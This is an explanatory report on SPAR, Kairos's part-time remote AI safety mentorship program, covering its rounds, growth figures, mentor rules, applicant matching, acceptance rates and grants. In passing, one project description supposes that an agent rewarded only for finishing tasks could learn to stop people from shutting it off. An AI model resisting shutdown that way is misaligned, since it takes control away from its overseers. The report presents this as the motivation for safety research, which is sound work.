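# SPAR, the AI safety research mentorship program run by Kairos: rounds, mentors, matching and scale

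## What SPAR is and how it has grown under Kairos

The Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR) is a part-time, remote program in which experienced researchers lead people newer to the field in three-month projects on the risks of advanced AI. Alignment is the problem of making AI systems follow human intentions. SPAR now also accepts projects on policy, security and AI-enabled biological threats. Kairos, a nonprofit started in 2024 to bring more people into AI safety work, has run SPAR since the Spring 2025 round and calls it the largest research fellowship in the field. Nearly every published figure on SPAR's size also comes from Kairos, often from posts written to recruit applicants or staff, and the figures do not always agree.

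### How a round works

Mentors propose projects, and people apply to join them. The mentees they choose work remotely for 5 to 20 hours a week over about three months. The program invites anyone from undergraduates to mid-career professionals to apply and doesn't require research experience, according to SPAR's front page, *Research program for AI risks*. The Fall 2026 listing on Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* gives the mentors' commitment as 2 to 10 hours a week and classes the work as volunteering.

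Kairos sets the timetable for the round, recruits mentors and mentees, manages the matching, checks in with teams, makes project grants and runs Demo Day, an online event at the end where teams present posters and short talks. Teams may continue working together afterwards. In its call for Spring 2025 applicants, SPAR said that mentors can do more research with a team than alone and learn to manage one, while mentees find out whether the work suits them. It said that both also end up with something to show an employer.

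SPAR runs two rounds a year, one from mid-February to mid-May and one from mid-September into December. The run-up to a round can take longer than the round itself. For Spring 2026, mentors applied between 5 November and 5 December and heard back on 15 December. Mentees applied from 17 December to 14 January and heard back in the first week of February, and research began on 16 February. The fall calendar is similar. For Fall 2025, SPAR took mentor applications until 20 July and mentee applications from 27 July to 20 August.

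Anyone who misses a deadline therefore waits about half a year for the next round. Kairos (2026) reminded people the day before the Spring 2026 deadline that the round was probably the only one until fall. Kairos has suggested possible changes to the program, including a third round per year and stipends.

### From student groups to Kairos

SPAR began as a student-run program for students. On an early web page, SPAR said that groups at UC Berkeley, Georgia Tech and Stanford had organized the program to match students around the world with "advisors", whom it now calls mentors. The organizers took applications in two waves because Berkeley and Georgia Tech use semesters and Stanford uses quarters. For the second wave, SPAR sought senior graduate students, faculty and professionals as advisors, and especially hoped for more governance and engineering projects. Much of that design survives,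 including the three-month projects and the rolling review of applications.

SPAR moved to Kairos in late 2024. On 25 October, *Introducing Kairos* (Covarrubias and Topaz, 2024) presented the new organization as the home for two existing programs: SPAR, by then "on its fifth iteration", and the Fieldbuilder Support Program, which mentors the organizers of university AI safety groups. On 5 November, *Apply to be a mentor in SPAR!* (agucova, 2024) opened mentor applications for Spring 2025, which it described as the first round under Kairos.

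### The rounds since the handover

| Round | Research period | Projects | Mentors | Mentees | Applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | 10 February to 17 May 2025 | 46 listed; 45+ at Demo Day | Unknown | 160+ reported | Unknown |
| Fall 2025 | 15 September to 20 December 2025 | 80+ listed; 90+ at Demo Day | Unknown | 200+ planned; 309 reported | Total unknown |
| Spring 2026 | 16 February to 16 May 2026 | 137 listed; 100+ at Demo Day | 130+ | 400+ reported | 2,400 |
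| Fall 2026 | Three months; dates unknown | Unknown | Unknown | "Well over 500" expected; final number unknown | 6,000 |

The figures for listed projects and planned mentees date from before each round, when SPAR was looking for applicants, and the other figures date from during or after the round. For Spring 2025, the project counts from before and after the round began agree. SPAR offered 46 projects in December 2024, and in its Demo Day invitation in May 2025 it reported more than 45 projects and more than 160 researchers working under mentors.

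SPAR expected to accept over 200 mentees for its 80-odd projects in Fall 2025. Kairos later reported that the round had 80 projects and 309 mentees in 55 countries, about 50% more mentees than it had announced. By December, *Register for SPAR Demo Day on Saturday, Dec 13* (Topaz, rebecca_baron and Covarrubias, 2025) was advertising more than 90 projects.

For Spring 2026, SPAR advertised "130+" projects, and its project list shows 137. Kairos' job advertisement *Head of SPAR*, published in the first half of 2026, lists more than 400 mentees, 130 mentors and 2,000 applicants per cohort. Mentors and projects need not match one to one, since the first project on the list has two mentors. *AI Safety Events & Training* (AISafety.com, 2026) announced a smaller number of projects, "100+", for the closing Demo Day on 23 May. Some projects may have found no suitable mentees, and some teams may have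 stopped early or preferred not to present, but the figures are too rounded to show which.

Fall 2026 is the least documented round so far. Mentors had until 17 July to apply, and Kairos said in its September funding announcement that it expected to accept "well over 500 mentees". The start date, project count and final intake are hard to find publicly. It is also hard to find any call for Spring 2027, although mentor applications for both previous spring rounds had opened by early November. It would be safer to check with Kairos before counting on a February 2027 start.

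The three completed rounds had roughly 870 mentee places in total, based on reported intakes. Team size has hardly changed, with about three and a half mentees per project in Spring 2025, three to four in Fall 2025, and about three in Spring 2026. SPAR has grown by finding more mentors with projects to offer, and its further growth depends on whether it can keep finding them. Biosecurity, first included in Spring 2026, added only 11 projects.

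### Where the figures disagree

Kairos has made two claims about growth that at first don't seem to fit its own numbers. One is that Spring 2026 was about 50% larger than Fall 2025. An increase from 80 projects to 130 is more than 60%, and from 80 to 137 it is 71%. The Fall 2025 round probably ended up with more projects than its call had listed. Topaz and colleagues advertised about 90 for Demo Day, and 137 is 52% more than that. The claim cannot be about people, because the number of mentees rose by only about 30%, from 309 to just over 400.

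Kairos's other claim, that SPAR had quintupled in size since "we adopted it", is harder to reconcile with the public figures. Kairos made the claim in September 2026 and put the expected intake of over 500 in brackets beside it, which implies a starting point of about 100 mentees. Yet the first round under Kairos had more than 160, and five times that would be more than 800. Perhaps Kairos was counting from the last round before the handover, for which no figure is readily available, or perhaps "well over 500" was a cautious description of a much larger intake. It is safer to say that the program has a little more than tripled in a year and a half, which is still fast growth and is what the public figures support.

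Kairos reports 2,400 "applications" for the round before Fall 2026 and 6,000 for Fall 2026, but doesn't say whether it is counting people or project applications, which are far more numerous because one person may apply to several projects. The figures probably count people. Kairos's *Head of SPAR* posting mentions more than 2,000 "applicants" per cohort, which is close to 2,400. Spread over 137 projects, 2,400 project applications would average fewer than 18 each, whereas a single project in Fall 2025 received 249, according to SPAR's *Advice for applying*. The same page urges people to apply to many projects, so 2,000 people are unlikely to have sent only 2,400 applications between them.

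No total number of applicants is public for Fall 2025. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025), a participant's account, puts the acceptance rate at around 18% for what must have been that round, since Spring 2026 applications opened only on the day the account appeared. With 309 mentees, that rate implies about 1,700 applicants, though this estimate is rough and depends on one person's figure. If it is close, applicant numbers grew by some 40% between Fall 2025 and Spring 2026 and then by 150% between Spring and Fall 2026. The 40% increase would be slower than the growth Kairos described in an autumn 2025 hiring post, where it said it had doubled applications with every cohort.

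The number of places has grown more slowly than the number of applications. Applications rose two and a half times between Spring and Fall 2026, while the expected intake rose from just over 400 to over 500.

### What made the growth possible

Kairos built its early strategy around programs where each additional participant costs little, and SPAR is one of them. Its mentors are unpaid, and its mentees work part-time from home. When Kairos advertised for a head of SPAR in 2026, it was still only considering stipends for either group. MATS, a selective full-time program in the same field, pays its participants and, according to AISafety.com's listing for the autumn 2026 round, gives them ten weeks in offices in Berkeley or London. To add a hundred people, MATS would need to find desks and pay for them, while SPAR could add that many without either if enough mentors volunteered.

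In January 2026, Kairos had only three employees, who ran both SPAR and a fellowship for university organizers. The previous autumn, it had advertised for a part-time contractor to help with a round of more than 300 mentees. The contractor would work at least seven hours a week, coordinating workshops, helping to organize Demo Day and meeting participants one-on-one. Kairos wrote in the *Head of SPAR* posting that SPAR had "outgrown the bandwidth currently available to it".

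Kairos changed course in February 2026, when it decided to expand both its team and its range of projects. By September it had twelve employees and was aiming for eighteen by the end of the year. The money comes from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which committed $50 million over two years.

The $50 million is for all of Kairos. Besides SPAR, it has to cover support for university groups, in-person workshops, a residency for generalists, a shared database of job candidates, an incubator for new organizations and a team for short-lived projects. One of the ten jobs that Kairos advertised with the announcement was for SPAR. The announcement doesn't break the funding down by program, so it can't be used to calculate SPAR's cost per mentee.

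Kairos plans to keep expanding SPAR and to give each team more support. It has hired a new lead for the program, intends to add research managers, and no longer wants to hold down variable costs such as computing power. These changes partly abandon the model that made SPAR's growth cheap. If the plan goes ahead, each additional mentee will cost more than before, and the past ratio of staff to participants will be a poor guide for anyone who wants to copy the program.

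Kairos also defends spending on beginners. It used to worry that people early in their careers would not become useful in time if transformative AI arrived soon. At the time, it estimated that the best of them would take one to three years to have an impact. It now estimates five to nine months for the most promising, which in SPAR's case means roughly the top tenth. This estimate is based on Kairos's own observations of people it had already identified as strong, so it is weak evidence about the typical mentee.

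### Why applications jumped

Kairos attributes the 6,000 applications mainly to growing public interest in AI safety and reports that other organizations have seen similar increases. Many applicants said they applied because of recent events, including the release of Claude Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic, and an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Kairos says more people now understand the worry that humans could lose control of AI systems without needing it explained.

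Kairos adds that "a lot more applications now seem to be of lower quality". The number of strong applications has also grown, but more slowly. Kairos has published no figures for either group, so the 6,000 figure measures interest but doesn't show how many additional capable researchers SPAR could now take on. Kairos says it has had to automate much of its operations and screening to handle the volume.

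Some commenters on Kairos's funding announcement were wary of the pace. One warned that scaling too quickly could produce an organization that its leaders cannot steer. Another thought that Kairos was pursuing too many new directions and overestimating how clear the criteria for success were in each. In another exchange, a commenter asked whether training more safety researchers might help AI companies move faster. A university group organizer who knows Kairos's programs replied that Kairos screens for people who care about making AI go well. The organizer argued that safety work is so neglected that training one safety researcher would be worth it even if it meant inadvertently training another who advances AI capabilities. The questioner was not persuaded, and wanted a robust program that encourages people to leave jobs where they are making matters worse.

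## Proposing a project: who the mentors are and what they work on

SPAR's rules for mentors affect how many people get a place and what they work on. Prospective mentors send a proposal to Kairos, which decides whether to accept it. Kairos adds accepted projects to a public list, and the mentors write the questions that applicants must answer.

### From proposal to listing

For Spring 2026, SPAR gave mentors a deadline of 5 December 2025 on its front page but 30 November in its call for mentors on the Effective Altruism Forum. It may have extended the deadline later, but the earlier date is safer to plan around.

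Mentee applications opened two days after mentors heard back. In the previous round, applications opened a week after the mentor deadline. Mentors have little time to rework a project between acceptance and listing, so it makes sense to draft the application questions along with the proposal.

Mentors can cancel a project if they find no suitable applicants. They can also lead a project together, and run several at once if they can give each one the supervision they promised. In Spring 2026, for example, Jeff Sebo and Toni Sims were both among the mentors on at least two projects about the legal and economic status of AI systems.

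### Who can be a mentor

SPAR usually wants mentors with at least as much research experience as a late-stage PhD student or a MATS participant. The experience can be in AI safety or, since Spring 2026, in biosecurity. According to SPAR's page for Spring 2026 mentors, *Work with promising talent to advance your research agenda*, senior graduate students, postdocs, academic faculty and professionals at a lab can propose any project within SPAR's focus areas. Junior graduate students and MATS participants have to propose projects close to their existing research. Everyone else needs credentials that make it very clear they can lead the project, and SPAR accepts undergraduates as mentors only in exceptional circumstances.

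These rules fit universities and AI labs better than policy work. Read literally, they put an experienced think tank analyst in the "everyone else" group. Such people do become mentors, as the employers below show, but a governance researcher would be wise to describe their relevant experience rather than rely on a job title.

Mentors don't need to have supervised anyone before, so some mentees will work with a person who is also learning how to run a team. On its Spring 2025 homepage, *Build AI Safety Skills Through Mentorship*, SPAR told more junior mentors that they could use a project to find out whether leading research suited them. For Fall 2025, it promised guidance to new mentors.

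### Whether the bar has changed

SPAR barely screened mentors before Kairos took over. In the 2024 page *Information on being a mentor*, the organizers wrote that mentors did not need to go through an application process. They expected to host every proposal by default and to contact mentors privately if a project didn't meet their guidelines. For technical projects, they had in mind graduate students and academics in computer science, and technical staff in the AI industry. For governance projects, they suggested social scientists and policy researchers in government, nonprofits and think tanks.

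In its first call for mentors under Kairos, in November 2024, SPAR invited graduate students, academics, full-time safety researchers, independent researchers and people who had done full-time research in programs such as MATS. It used the same list for Fall 2025. For Spring 2026, it switched to the late-PhD-or-MATS standard, which seems stricter because "graduate student" could include someone just starting a master's degree.

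When SPAR opened Spring 2026 to mentees, however, it said that it had grown without changing its admission bar for mentors. The more detailed rules largely support this. On its mentor page for Spring 2025, SPAR already let senior people choose their topics, kept junior people close to their existing work and admitted undergraduates only in exceptional cases. One of the few differences is that the new page slightly widens free choice of topic, from technical staff at AI labs to any "professional at a lab".

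Outsiders can't check how strictly Kairos applies these rules. It doesn't appear to have published how many people apply to be mentors or how many it rejects, and it could have become more or less selective without changing its website. MATS has been more open. In a discussion under the heading *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*, a commenter writing on behalf of MATS put its mentor acceptance rate at 27% for Winter 2026, down from 100% in Summer 2022. Equivalent figures for SPAR would help a funder judge whether the program has grown by attracting more good mentors or by turning fewer people away.

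### What makes a suitable project

A proposed project has to fit into one round of part-time work. The proposal needs a clear "theory of change", an account of how the work would help reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI. Its subject should be technical safety, policy and governance, strategy, security or biosecurity. The mentor chooses the team size, which can be as small as one mentee.

That leaves room for fairly modest work. SPAR's suggestions for Spring 2025 included reviewing risk assessment methods, proposing ways for countries to coordinate, and repeating the experiments in published safety papers. It also suggested building a filter for language model output, or an interface for red-teaming (deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses). None of these requires a new theory, and a small team of newcomers could plausibly finish one in three months.

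Biosecurity projects don't have to be about AI, but they must have the potential to help prevent or limit AI-assisted biological attacks. For example, a project on detecting outbreaks early could qualify if its methods would work against such an attack as well as a natural epidemic. Because teams work remotely, SPAR normally turns down projects that involve laboratory work. This rules out most experimental biology and favors computer-based work, such as modeling or policy analysis.

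SPAR has widened its scope twice under Kairos. In November 2024, it sought projects on technical safety, policy and governance, strategy, or security. For Fall 2025, it added the societal effects of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change the world on the scale of the industrial revolution. For Spring 2026, it accepted any project related to making transformative AI go well. The call for that round mentioned biosecurity, AI welfare (whether AI systems have interests that people should take into account), and gradual disempowerment (the worry that humans could lose influence little by little as AI takes over more of the economy and government).

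The tests on SPAR's mentor page are narrower than this invitation. They still require a link to catastrophic risk and leave out AI welfare, although SPAR went on to list six AI welfare projects. An idea that fits the invitation but not the tests is therefore worth asking SPAR about.

### Where mentors work

SPAR promotes each round partly by naming its mentors' employers. For Spring 2026, it named two AI companies, Google DeepMind and Goodfire, which specializes in studying the inner workings of AI models, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. The research organizations and think tanks included RAND, the American Enterprise Institute, Apollo Research, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Rethink Priorities and SecureBio. Other mentors came from Cambridge, Harvard, Oxford and MIT. Earlier rounds had mentors from Redwood Research and METR,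 two nonprofits that work on AI safety, and from Carnegie Mellon University.

At least one Anthropic researcher has been a SPAR mentor, though SPAR didn't name Anthropic among the employers in these calls. According to MATS, Nina Panickssery took part in its summer 2023 program, joined Anthropic as a research scientist and has since mentored several SPAR and MATS cohorts on language model alignment.

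SPAR says in a footnote that some mentors take part in a personal capacity. A mentor's job at Google DeepMind doesn't mean that the company has endorsed the project or that mentees will get access to its models or staff. The lists of employers also don't show how many mentors work at each one. In January 2026, SPAR's front page listed mentors by name but not by employer.

### How the subjects divide

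SPAR gave this breakdown when it opened Spring 2026 to mentees. The percentages use the 137 projects on its public list as the total.

| Subject | Projects | Share of 137 |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment, evaluations and control | About 58 | 42% |
| Policy and governance | About 45 | 33% |
| Security | About 21 | 15% |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 18 | 13% |
| Biosecurity | 11 | 8% |
| Philosophy of AI | 7 | 5% |
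| AI welfare | 6 | 4% |

Evaluations test what AI systems can do and how they behave. Control means keeping AI systems from causing harm even if they are not aligned. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out, piece by piece, how a neural network produces its output.

The subject counts add up to 166, which is 29 more than the number of projects, so some projects must count under more than one subject. If every project has one or two labels, then 29 projects, about a fifth of the list, have two. For example, a project could easily belong to both AI security and policy. SPAR's description of AI security includes "hardware-enabled governance", which means using features of computer chips to enforce rules on AI, and its policy category includes compute governance, which concerns who gets to use large amounts of computing power.

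Governance projects make up about a third of the list, a share that has changed little since the previous round. For Fall 2025, SPAR advertised more than 30 AI policy projects out of more than 80, after what it called a substantial increase in their share. That is about 38% if the total was 80, or 33% if it was the 90 that Kairos later advertised for Demo Day. In Spring 2026 the number of governance projects rose to about 45, roughly in line with the program's overall growth. The comparison is loose because the Spring 2026 category explicitly includes AI strategy and the Fall 2025 count may not.

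Technical projects make up between half and 71% of the list. The exact share is unclear because some projects have more than one label. Alignment, interpretability and security have 97 labels between them, so they cover at most 71% of the list. If the governance, biosecurity, philosophy and welfare projects did not overlap with one another or with the technical ones, there would be 69 of them, leaving 68 technical projects, or half the list. SPAR is therefore mainly a technical program, but one with a large governance side.

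Technical and governance projects run on the same calendar and under the same rules for mentors, rather than as separate tracks. They also appear on one list, where SPAR suggests looking for keywords such as "law" or "PyTorch", a software library for building neural networks. People apply to individual projects, so someone with a mixed background can try for both kinds. MATS uses a more formal structure. Applicants to its Summer 2026 program chose among tracks, streams and mentors, and their choices determined whether they had to complete extra steps such as coding tests or writing samples.

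The balance of subjects at SPAR therefore depends heavily on who offers to mentor. Kairos can widen the scope, recruit in particular fields and reject proposals, but it can't list a project that nobody has offered to lead. In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (2026), Pranjal Garg, who has applied to AI safety programs, compares fellowship projects to bets and sorts the public project lists of SPAR, MATS and two other fellowships by theme to see what the field was betting on in training new researchers. The comparison only partly fits SPAR, because the 58 projects on alignment, evaluations and control may reflect which researchers had time for mentees as much as where Kairos thinks the field needs people.

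### Two examples

"Using RL to train shutdownable agents", a technical project from an earlier round, looked at using reinforcement learning (RL) to train AI agents that people can shut down. In RL, developers train a system by rewarding some of its actions. An agent rewarded only for finishing tasks could learn to stop people from switching it off, because it can't finish anything once it is off.

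One governance project in Spring 2026 was "Preparing for AI Legal Personhood", led by Jeff Sebo, Diana Mocanu, Visa Kurki and Toni Sims. Legal personhood is the status that allows a company, for example, to own property and to sue or be sued. The project concerned the ethical, legal and political issues that would arise if AI systems had a similar status.

Kairos promoted the personhood project as one of the round's AI welfare projects, although it would fit just as well under policy. Another AI welfare project, led by Arvo Munoz Moran, was much more mathematical. It explored using Bayesian methods, which update probabilities as new evidence comes in, to model whether AI systems are conscious. A project labeled AI welfare could therefore involve reading case law or building a statistical model.

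## Applying as a mentee and being matched to a project

People apply to particular SPAR projects, such as the two above, rather than to the program as a whole. They fill in one general application and then answer each project's own questions. Each mentor decides separately, so one may accept an applicant whom others reject.

### Who can apply

SPAR is open to students and professionals and doesn't require research experience, which many mentees lack. SPAR says on its front page that mentors often look for a technical background in a subject such as machine learning, cybersecurity, mathematics or biology, or for knowledge relevant to policy, such as law, economics or international relations.

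Individual mentors can ask for more. Some want knowledge of a research area or a software tool, and Kairos said, a little ambiguously, in its January 2026 reminder that prior research experience was "not required for all projects". SPAR urged people to apply for Spring 2026 even if they didn't meet every requirement, since many past mentees hadn't. That is a good reason to apply despite missing one requirement, but not despite lacking the project's main skill. In its advice to applicants, SPAR warns that brilliant people may be turned down because their skills don't match the project, and says previous research experience always helps.

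### From the project list to a decision

For Spring 2026, people could apply from 17 December to 14 January, and SPAR sent decisions between 2 and 6 February. SPAR announced in a banner on its site that a few mentors were accepting applications until 18 January, but applicants couldn't have known in advance which mentors would do so.

Applicants start by reading the project list, which had 137 entries that round. Garg, whose recent applications to AI safety programs had mostly failed, describes the work as mainly reading mentors' pages, "project after project". The weekly hours are also worth checking. SPAR usually gives a range of 5 to 20, but in January 2026 it advertised 5 to 40.

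In written answers to the general questions, SPAR advises applicants to name the tools and models they have used instead of claiming "ML experience", and to cite particular papers instead of saying that they follow the field. In answers to a mentor's own questions, it wants applicants to explain their reasoning. Someone who proposes an experiment should explain why it makes sense, what data it would produce, how to interpret them and how the findings would help AI safety.

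Interested mentors may then interview applicants. One Fall 2025 participant applied to five projects, two of which had no project-specific questions, and had two interviews of about half an hour each. Both covered the project and the participant's written answers, so time spent on those answers also helped in the interviews. The whole process took about nine hours and required no references. On an older version of its website, SPAR told applicants to be ready to interview or accept a place at short notice.

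### Why it helps to apply early

Most mentors review applications as they arrive, according to SPAR's call for Fall 2025 mentees. Under an earlier system, SPAR sent mentors a table of their applicants early in the application period, so they could start interviewing and choosing people immediately. Someone who applies on the last day may therefore reach a mentor who has already chosen a team, weeks before SPAR announces its decisions.

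The deadline matters even less for off-cycle projects, which start before the rest of the round. When SPAR opened Fall 2025 to mentees, it said these projects would focus on applications from the following two weeks. An applicant could therefore apply well before the general deadline of 20 August and still be too late for an off-cycle project.

SPAR hasn't published acceptance rates by application date, so outsiders can't tell how much applying early helps. It makes sense to send the best-fitting applications first and add others if time allows.

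### Who makes the choice

Mentors choose who joins their projects. SPAR tells them, "You make all the decisions here," and doesn't describe any central algorithm that assigns people to projects. Mentors write the questions, draw up the shortlist, and may take nobody, so even the strongest applicant for a project may not get a place on it.

It is less clear how much screening Kairos does itself, and whether it removes any applicants before a mentor sees them. Kairos advertised for a head of SPAR who would "manage project matching", which could mean choosing people or just keeping the process moving. On its older mentor page, SPAR offered to help mentors screen applicants if they needed it. The university group organizer who said Kairos screens for people who care about making AI go well also thought the amount of screening probably varied by program.

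Selection can also go wrong. The Fall 2025 participant with two interviews first received an email saying that every project had rejected them. Both mentors then asked the participant whether they had got in, and were surprised to learn of the rejection. There had apparently been a misunderstanding about how selection worked, and the participant was able to join after speaking to Kairos. One case doesn't show how common such mistakes are, but anyone rejected after an encouraging interview has good reason to check with the mentor.

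SPAR doesn't appear to have a current public rule for people who receive two offers. On its older site, SPAR said it had no official limit on how many projects a mentee could take on. If a mentee's projects totaled more than 30 hours a week, an organizer would ask whether they could manage the workload. The mentee made the choice, and mentors didn't compete or get priority. Since the rule may have changed, it would be wise to ask SPAR before accepting a second offer.

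### Screening after the 2026 surge

It is also unclear how Kairos's automated screening, adopted to handle the surge, affects SPAR applicants. Kairos (2026) described the screening in a September funding announcement that dealt with all its programs, and didn't explain what the software checks or whether it can reject someone without a person reading the application. Applicants have reason to take the general questions seriously, since an automated check could use those answers whichever projects they chose.

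SPAR may also compare applicants across projects. A collection of rejection letters from AI safety programs, updated in September 2026, includes a separate SPAR letter for the "top 10%". SPAR could have based that ranking on mentors' ratings, its own or both.

Kairos is testing Talent Commons, a database through which organizations can share information about applicants and participants with their consent. Kairos hopes the database could eventually support a unified application system for research programs, so that people wouldn't have to fill in similar forms for each one.

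### The chance of getting in

If roughly 400 of 2,400 applicants got a place in Spring 2026, the acceptance rate was about 17%. For Fall 2026, Kairos expected "well over 500" mentees. With 6,000 applicants, 500 places would give a rate of about 8%, and 600 would give 10%. These estimates assume that the applicant totals count people. If they count project applications, the share of people accepted would be higher.

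Applicants' overall chance of getting a place therefore fell by roughly half within a year. It probably fell less for strong applicants, because Kairos says high-quality applications grew more slowly than the total.

For Fall 2025, SPAR published the share of applicants who got into at least one project, broken down by how many projects they applied to. The last two columns of this table are estimates that assume every application had the same chance of success and that the results were independent.

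| Project applications sent | Actual acceptance rate | Assumed average number sent | Rate if chances were equal and independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 13% | 1.5 | 13% |
| 3–5 | 20% | 4 | 31% |
| 6–10 | 33% | 8 | 52% |

If each application has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* applications is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. A 13% success rate at 1.5 applications implies that *p* is about 9%. Eight applications would then give a 52% chance of a place, but the actual rate was 33%. Later applications therefore seem to add less than they would if the chances were independent. SPAR says that mentors judge each application separately, but the same person's applications share the same strengths and weaknesses.

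The comparison is less certain because the brackets are wide. If everyone in the three groups had sent exactly two, three and six applications respectively, the formula would predict 13%, 19% and 34%, almost the same as the actual rates. That is unlikely, but SPAR hasn't published the averages that would rule it out.

Differences between applicants could explain much of the gap. Suppose that 60% of applicants had no realistic chance anywhere and the other 40% had a 23% chance with each application. The three groups' overall rates would then be about 13%, 26% and 35%, much closer to the actual rates. In this made-up case, sending eight applications instead of one or two would raise the chance of an applicant in the 40% from 32% to 88%, but wouldn't help the other applicants.

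People who send many applications may also differ from those who send few. They may be better prepared or more determined, in which case some of them would have done well with fewer applications. Or they may put too little effort into each one and do worse on it. SPAR's figures can't separate these effects from the benefit of applying more, so going from two applications to eight may not raise a person's own chance from 13% to 33%.

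### How SPAR compares with full-time programs

*AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, November 2026) put acceptance rates at about 3–10% for selective full-time programs and closer to 20% for part-time remote ones. The Anthropic Fellows Program, which received more than 2,000 applications, accepted about 1.6%. Larkin took these figures from a roadmap published in May, before SPAR's Fall 2026 surge. The 20% figure originally comes from SPAR's own acceptance rate for people who sent three to five applications in Fall 2025.

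SPAR's estimated acceptance rate for Fall 2026, 8–10%, is within the range for full-time programs. This doesn't mean SPAR is as hard to get into, because a low rate may reflect many weak applications as well as a high standard.

The Fall 2025 participant also spent about 22 hours applying to MATS, more than twice as long as on SPAR. The MATS application included a coding test, a work test and two references, and the participant didn't get an offer. MATS offers more in return, with a stipend of $1,250 a week for twelve weeks of full-time work, according to Larkin. SPAR suits people who can't leave a job or degree, or who want to try research before committing to it.

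### Choosing where to apply

The choice of project can make a large difference to an applicant's chance of acceptance. In Fall 2025, the most popular project received 249 applications and the least popular received five, according to SPAR. If both had taken four people, about the average for the round, their acceptance rates would have been 1.6% and 80%. SPAR hasn't published the actual team sizes, and the mentor of the least popular project could have rejected all five applicants.

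SPAR marks less competitive projects with a "Fewer applications" badge, and applicants can filter the list to find them. The badge reflects only current application numbers, and SPAR warns that it may attract enough interest to fill the places quickly. A project may have few applicants because its subject is unfamiliar or because it requires a rare skill, and someone with that skill may have a very good chance of being accepted.

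Well-known mentors and organizations tend to attract more applicants. But SPAR tells prospective mentors that some mentors later hire their mentees or invite them to work on other projects, so people hoping for a job at a particular organization may reasonably accept longer odds to work with someone there. Still, SPAR thinks a project's fit with a person's skills and goals matters more than the mentor's profile, and fit also improves the chance of getting in. It makes sense to include one or two well-known mentors among several applications, but not to rely on them.

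SPAR encourages people to apply to as many projects as their time and energy allow. Applying seems to take a modest amount of time. The Fall 2025 participant spent about eight hours on five applications before the interviews and recommends sending about that many. Sending more is worthwhile as long as each application still gets careful answers. An extra application to a project that fits well probably helps more than one that repeats earlier answers with a few words changed.

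### Why mentors turn people down

SPAR gives several common reasons for rejection. Mentors often have more strong applicants than places, so the difference between accepted and rejected applicants can be small. Many mentors also need a specific skill and may reject an excellent applicant who lacks it. Criteria also vary between mentors and from round to round, so a person who applies again may do better.

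These explanations are plausible, but SPAR wrote them partly to encourage people to try again, and it doesn't say how often each one applies. SPAR acknowledges that some people need to build their skills first.

SPAR recommends that technical applicants do independent research, perhaps starting by replicating a published paper. It also suggests studying the curriculum of ARENA, a training program for engineers moving into alignment work. The curriculum is free online, according to Larkin. People interested in policy need good writing samples, so SPAR suggests writing a class paper on AI policy or starting a blog. A student could do either in the half-year before the next round.

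## Running a project and judging what comes of it

Each mentee works 5 to 20 hours a week, so a team of three puts in between about 200 and 780 hours over 13 weeks. One full-time researcher would take about five to twenty weeks to work that many hours. Because the range is so wide, it makes sense for mentors and mentees to agree on hours before they start.

### From the first week to Demo Day

SPAR requires mentees to write regular reports. In Spring 2025, it made midterm and final reports mandatory and the poster session optional, because it wanted every project to have "legible outputs". These reports would show what happened to projects that never became papers, but SPAR doesn't appear to publish them.

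Kairos also collects feedback halfway through. Staff follow up with mentees when this feedback points to a problem, according to *SPAR Research Manager*, a 2026 Kairos job advertisement. They also hold monthly events, such as workshops and talks.

Most guidance comes from the mentor. A mentor who divided 2 to 10 hours a week equally among three mentees would give each one between 40 minutes and 3 hours 20 minutes. But team sizes vary widely. Of the 43 projects that SPAR (2025) listed for its Spring 2025 Demo Day, six had a single mentee, and one had 24 mentees and two mentors. Even if both mentors worked the full 10 hours, each mentee's share would be 50 minutes. Applicants would benefit from asking how many people the mentor plans to accept.

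Demo Day takes place in Gather Town, a website where visitors move around a virtual venue and talk to people they meet. The December 2025 event had 90 minutes for posters and an hour for short talks. A visitor who wanted to see all of the more than 90 projects had less than a minute per poster. The career fair that followed included METR, MATS and Coefficient Giving, and SPAR participants had half an hour with the employers before the public joined. In Spring 2025, SPAR offered $2,000 each for the best poster and the best short talk, with smaller prizes for runners-up.

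Both 2025 Demo Days took place about a week before the research period officially ended, so some teams probably presented unfinished work. Teams that continue afterwards may publish months later.

### Money for research, but not for pay

Projects can apply for grants of up to $30,000 for expenses such as computing power and paid access to AI models. SPAR doesn't say how many projects get a grant or how large a typical one is. If all 137 projects in Spring 2026 had received the maximum, the grants would have cost about $4.1 million. The actual total was probably much lower, since many policy projects need little computing power and Kairos was still trying to keep such costs down.

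Kairos was considering stipends in mid-2026 but doesn't seem to have introduced them. It didn't mention them in its September plans for SPAR, and any later announcement of pay is hard to find. Applicants can therefore expect to work unpaid unless SPAR tells them otherwise.

MATS offered participants in its autumn 2026 program a stipend, housing, meals and $8,000 a month for computing. SPAR's largest grant, split among three mentees over three months, would come to about $3,300 a month each. That could still pay for a useful experiment, but it can't replace lost wages.

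### Supporting more than 400 mentees

Teams stayed small as SPAR grew, so the growth strained Kairos more than the typical mentor. At the start of 2026, Kairos had three employees to support more than 530 people in SPAR alone, which would have made it hard to notice a struggling team unless someone on it asked for help.

Kairos's job description for the new head of SPAR made that person responsible for the whole round, with other employees helping on parts of it. The planned research managers would be the main contact for mentors and mentees. They would check in regularly with mentors, help them keep projects to a manageable size and sort out difficulties within teams. They would also have a short one-on-one conversation with mentees during the round.

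Even a 15-minute conversation with each of 400 mentees would take 100 hours. Kairos expected its head of SPAR to manage two or more people within a year. If two research managers split 500 mentees, each would have time for brief check-ins with their 250 but not for close supervision. Kairos plans to concentrate the research managers' help on newer and less experienced mentors, whose teams are likely to need it most.

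The decision to stop holding down variable costs could help teams whose experiments need more computing power. But Kairos still wants to run SPAR with few staff for the program's size, and it was still advertising for a research manager in September 2026. It has not yet published anything on whether the changes have led to better research or fewer failed projects.

### Do most projects lead to papers?

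SPAR says most projects lead to published papers or preprints (papers posted online without waiting for peer review), with mentees as co-authors. It also says its research has appeared at NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and that TIME magazine has covered it.

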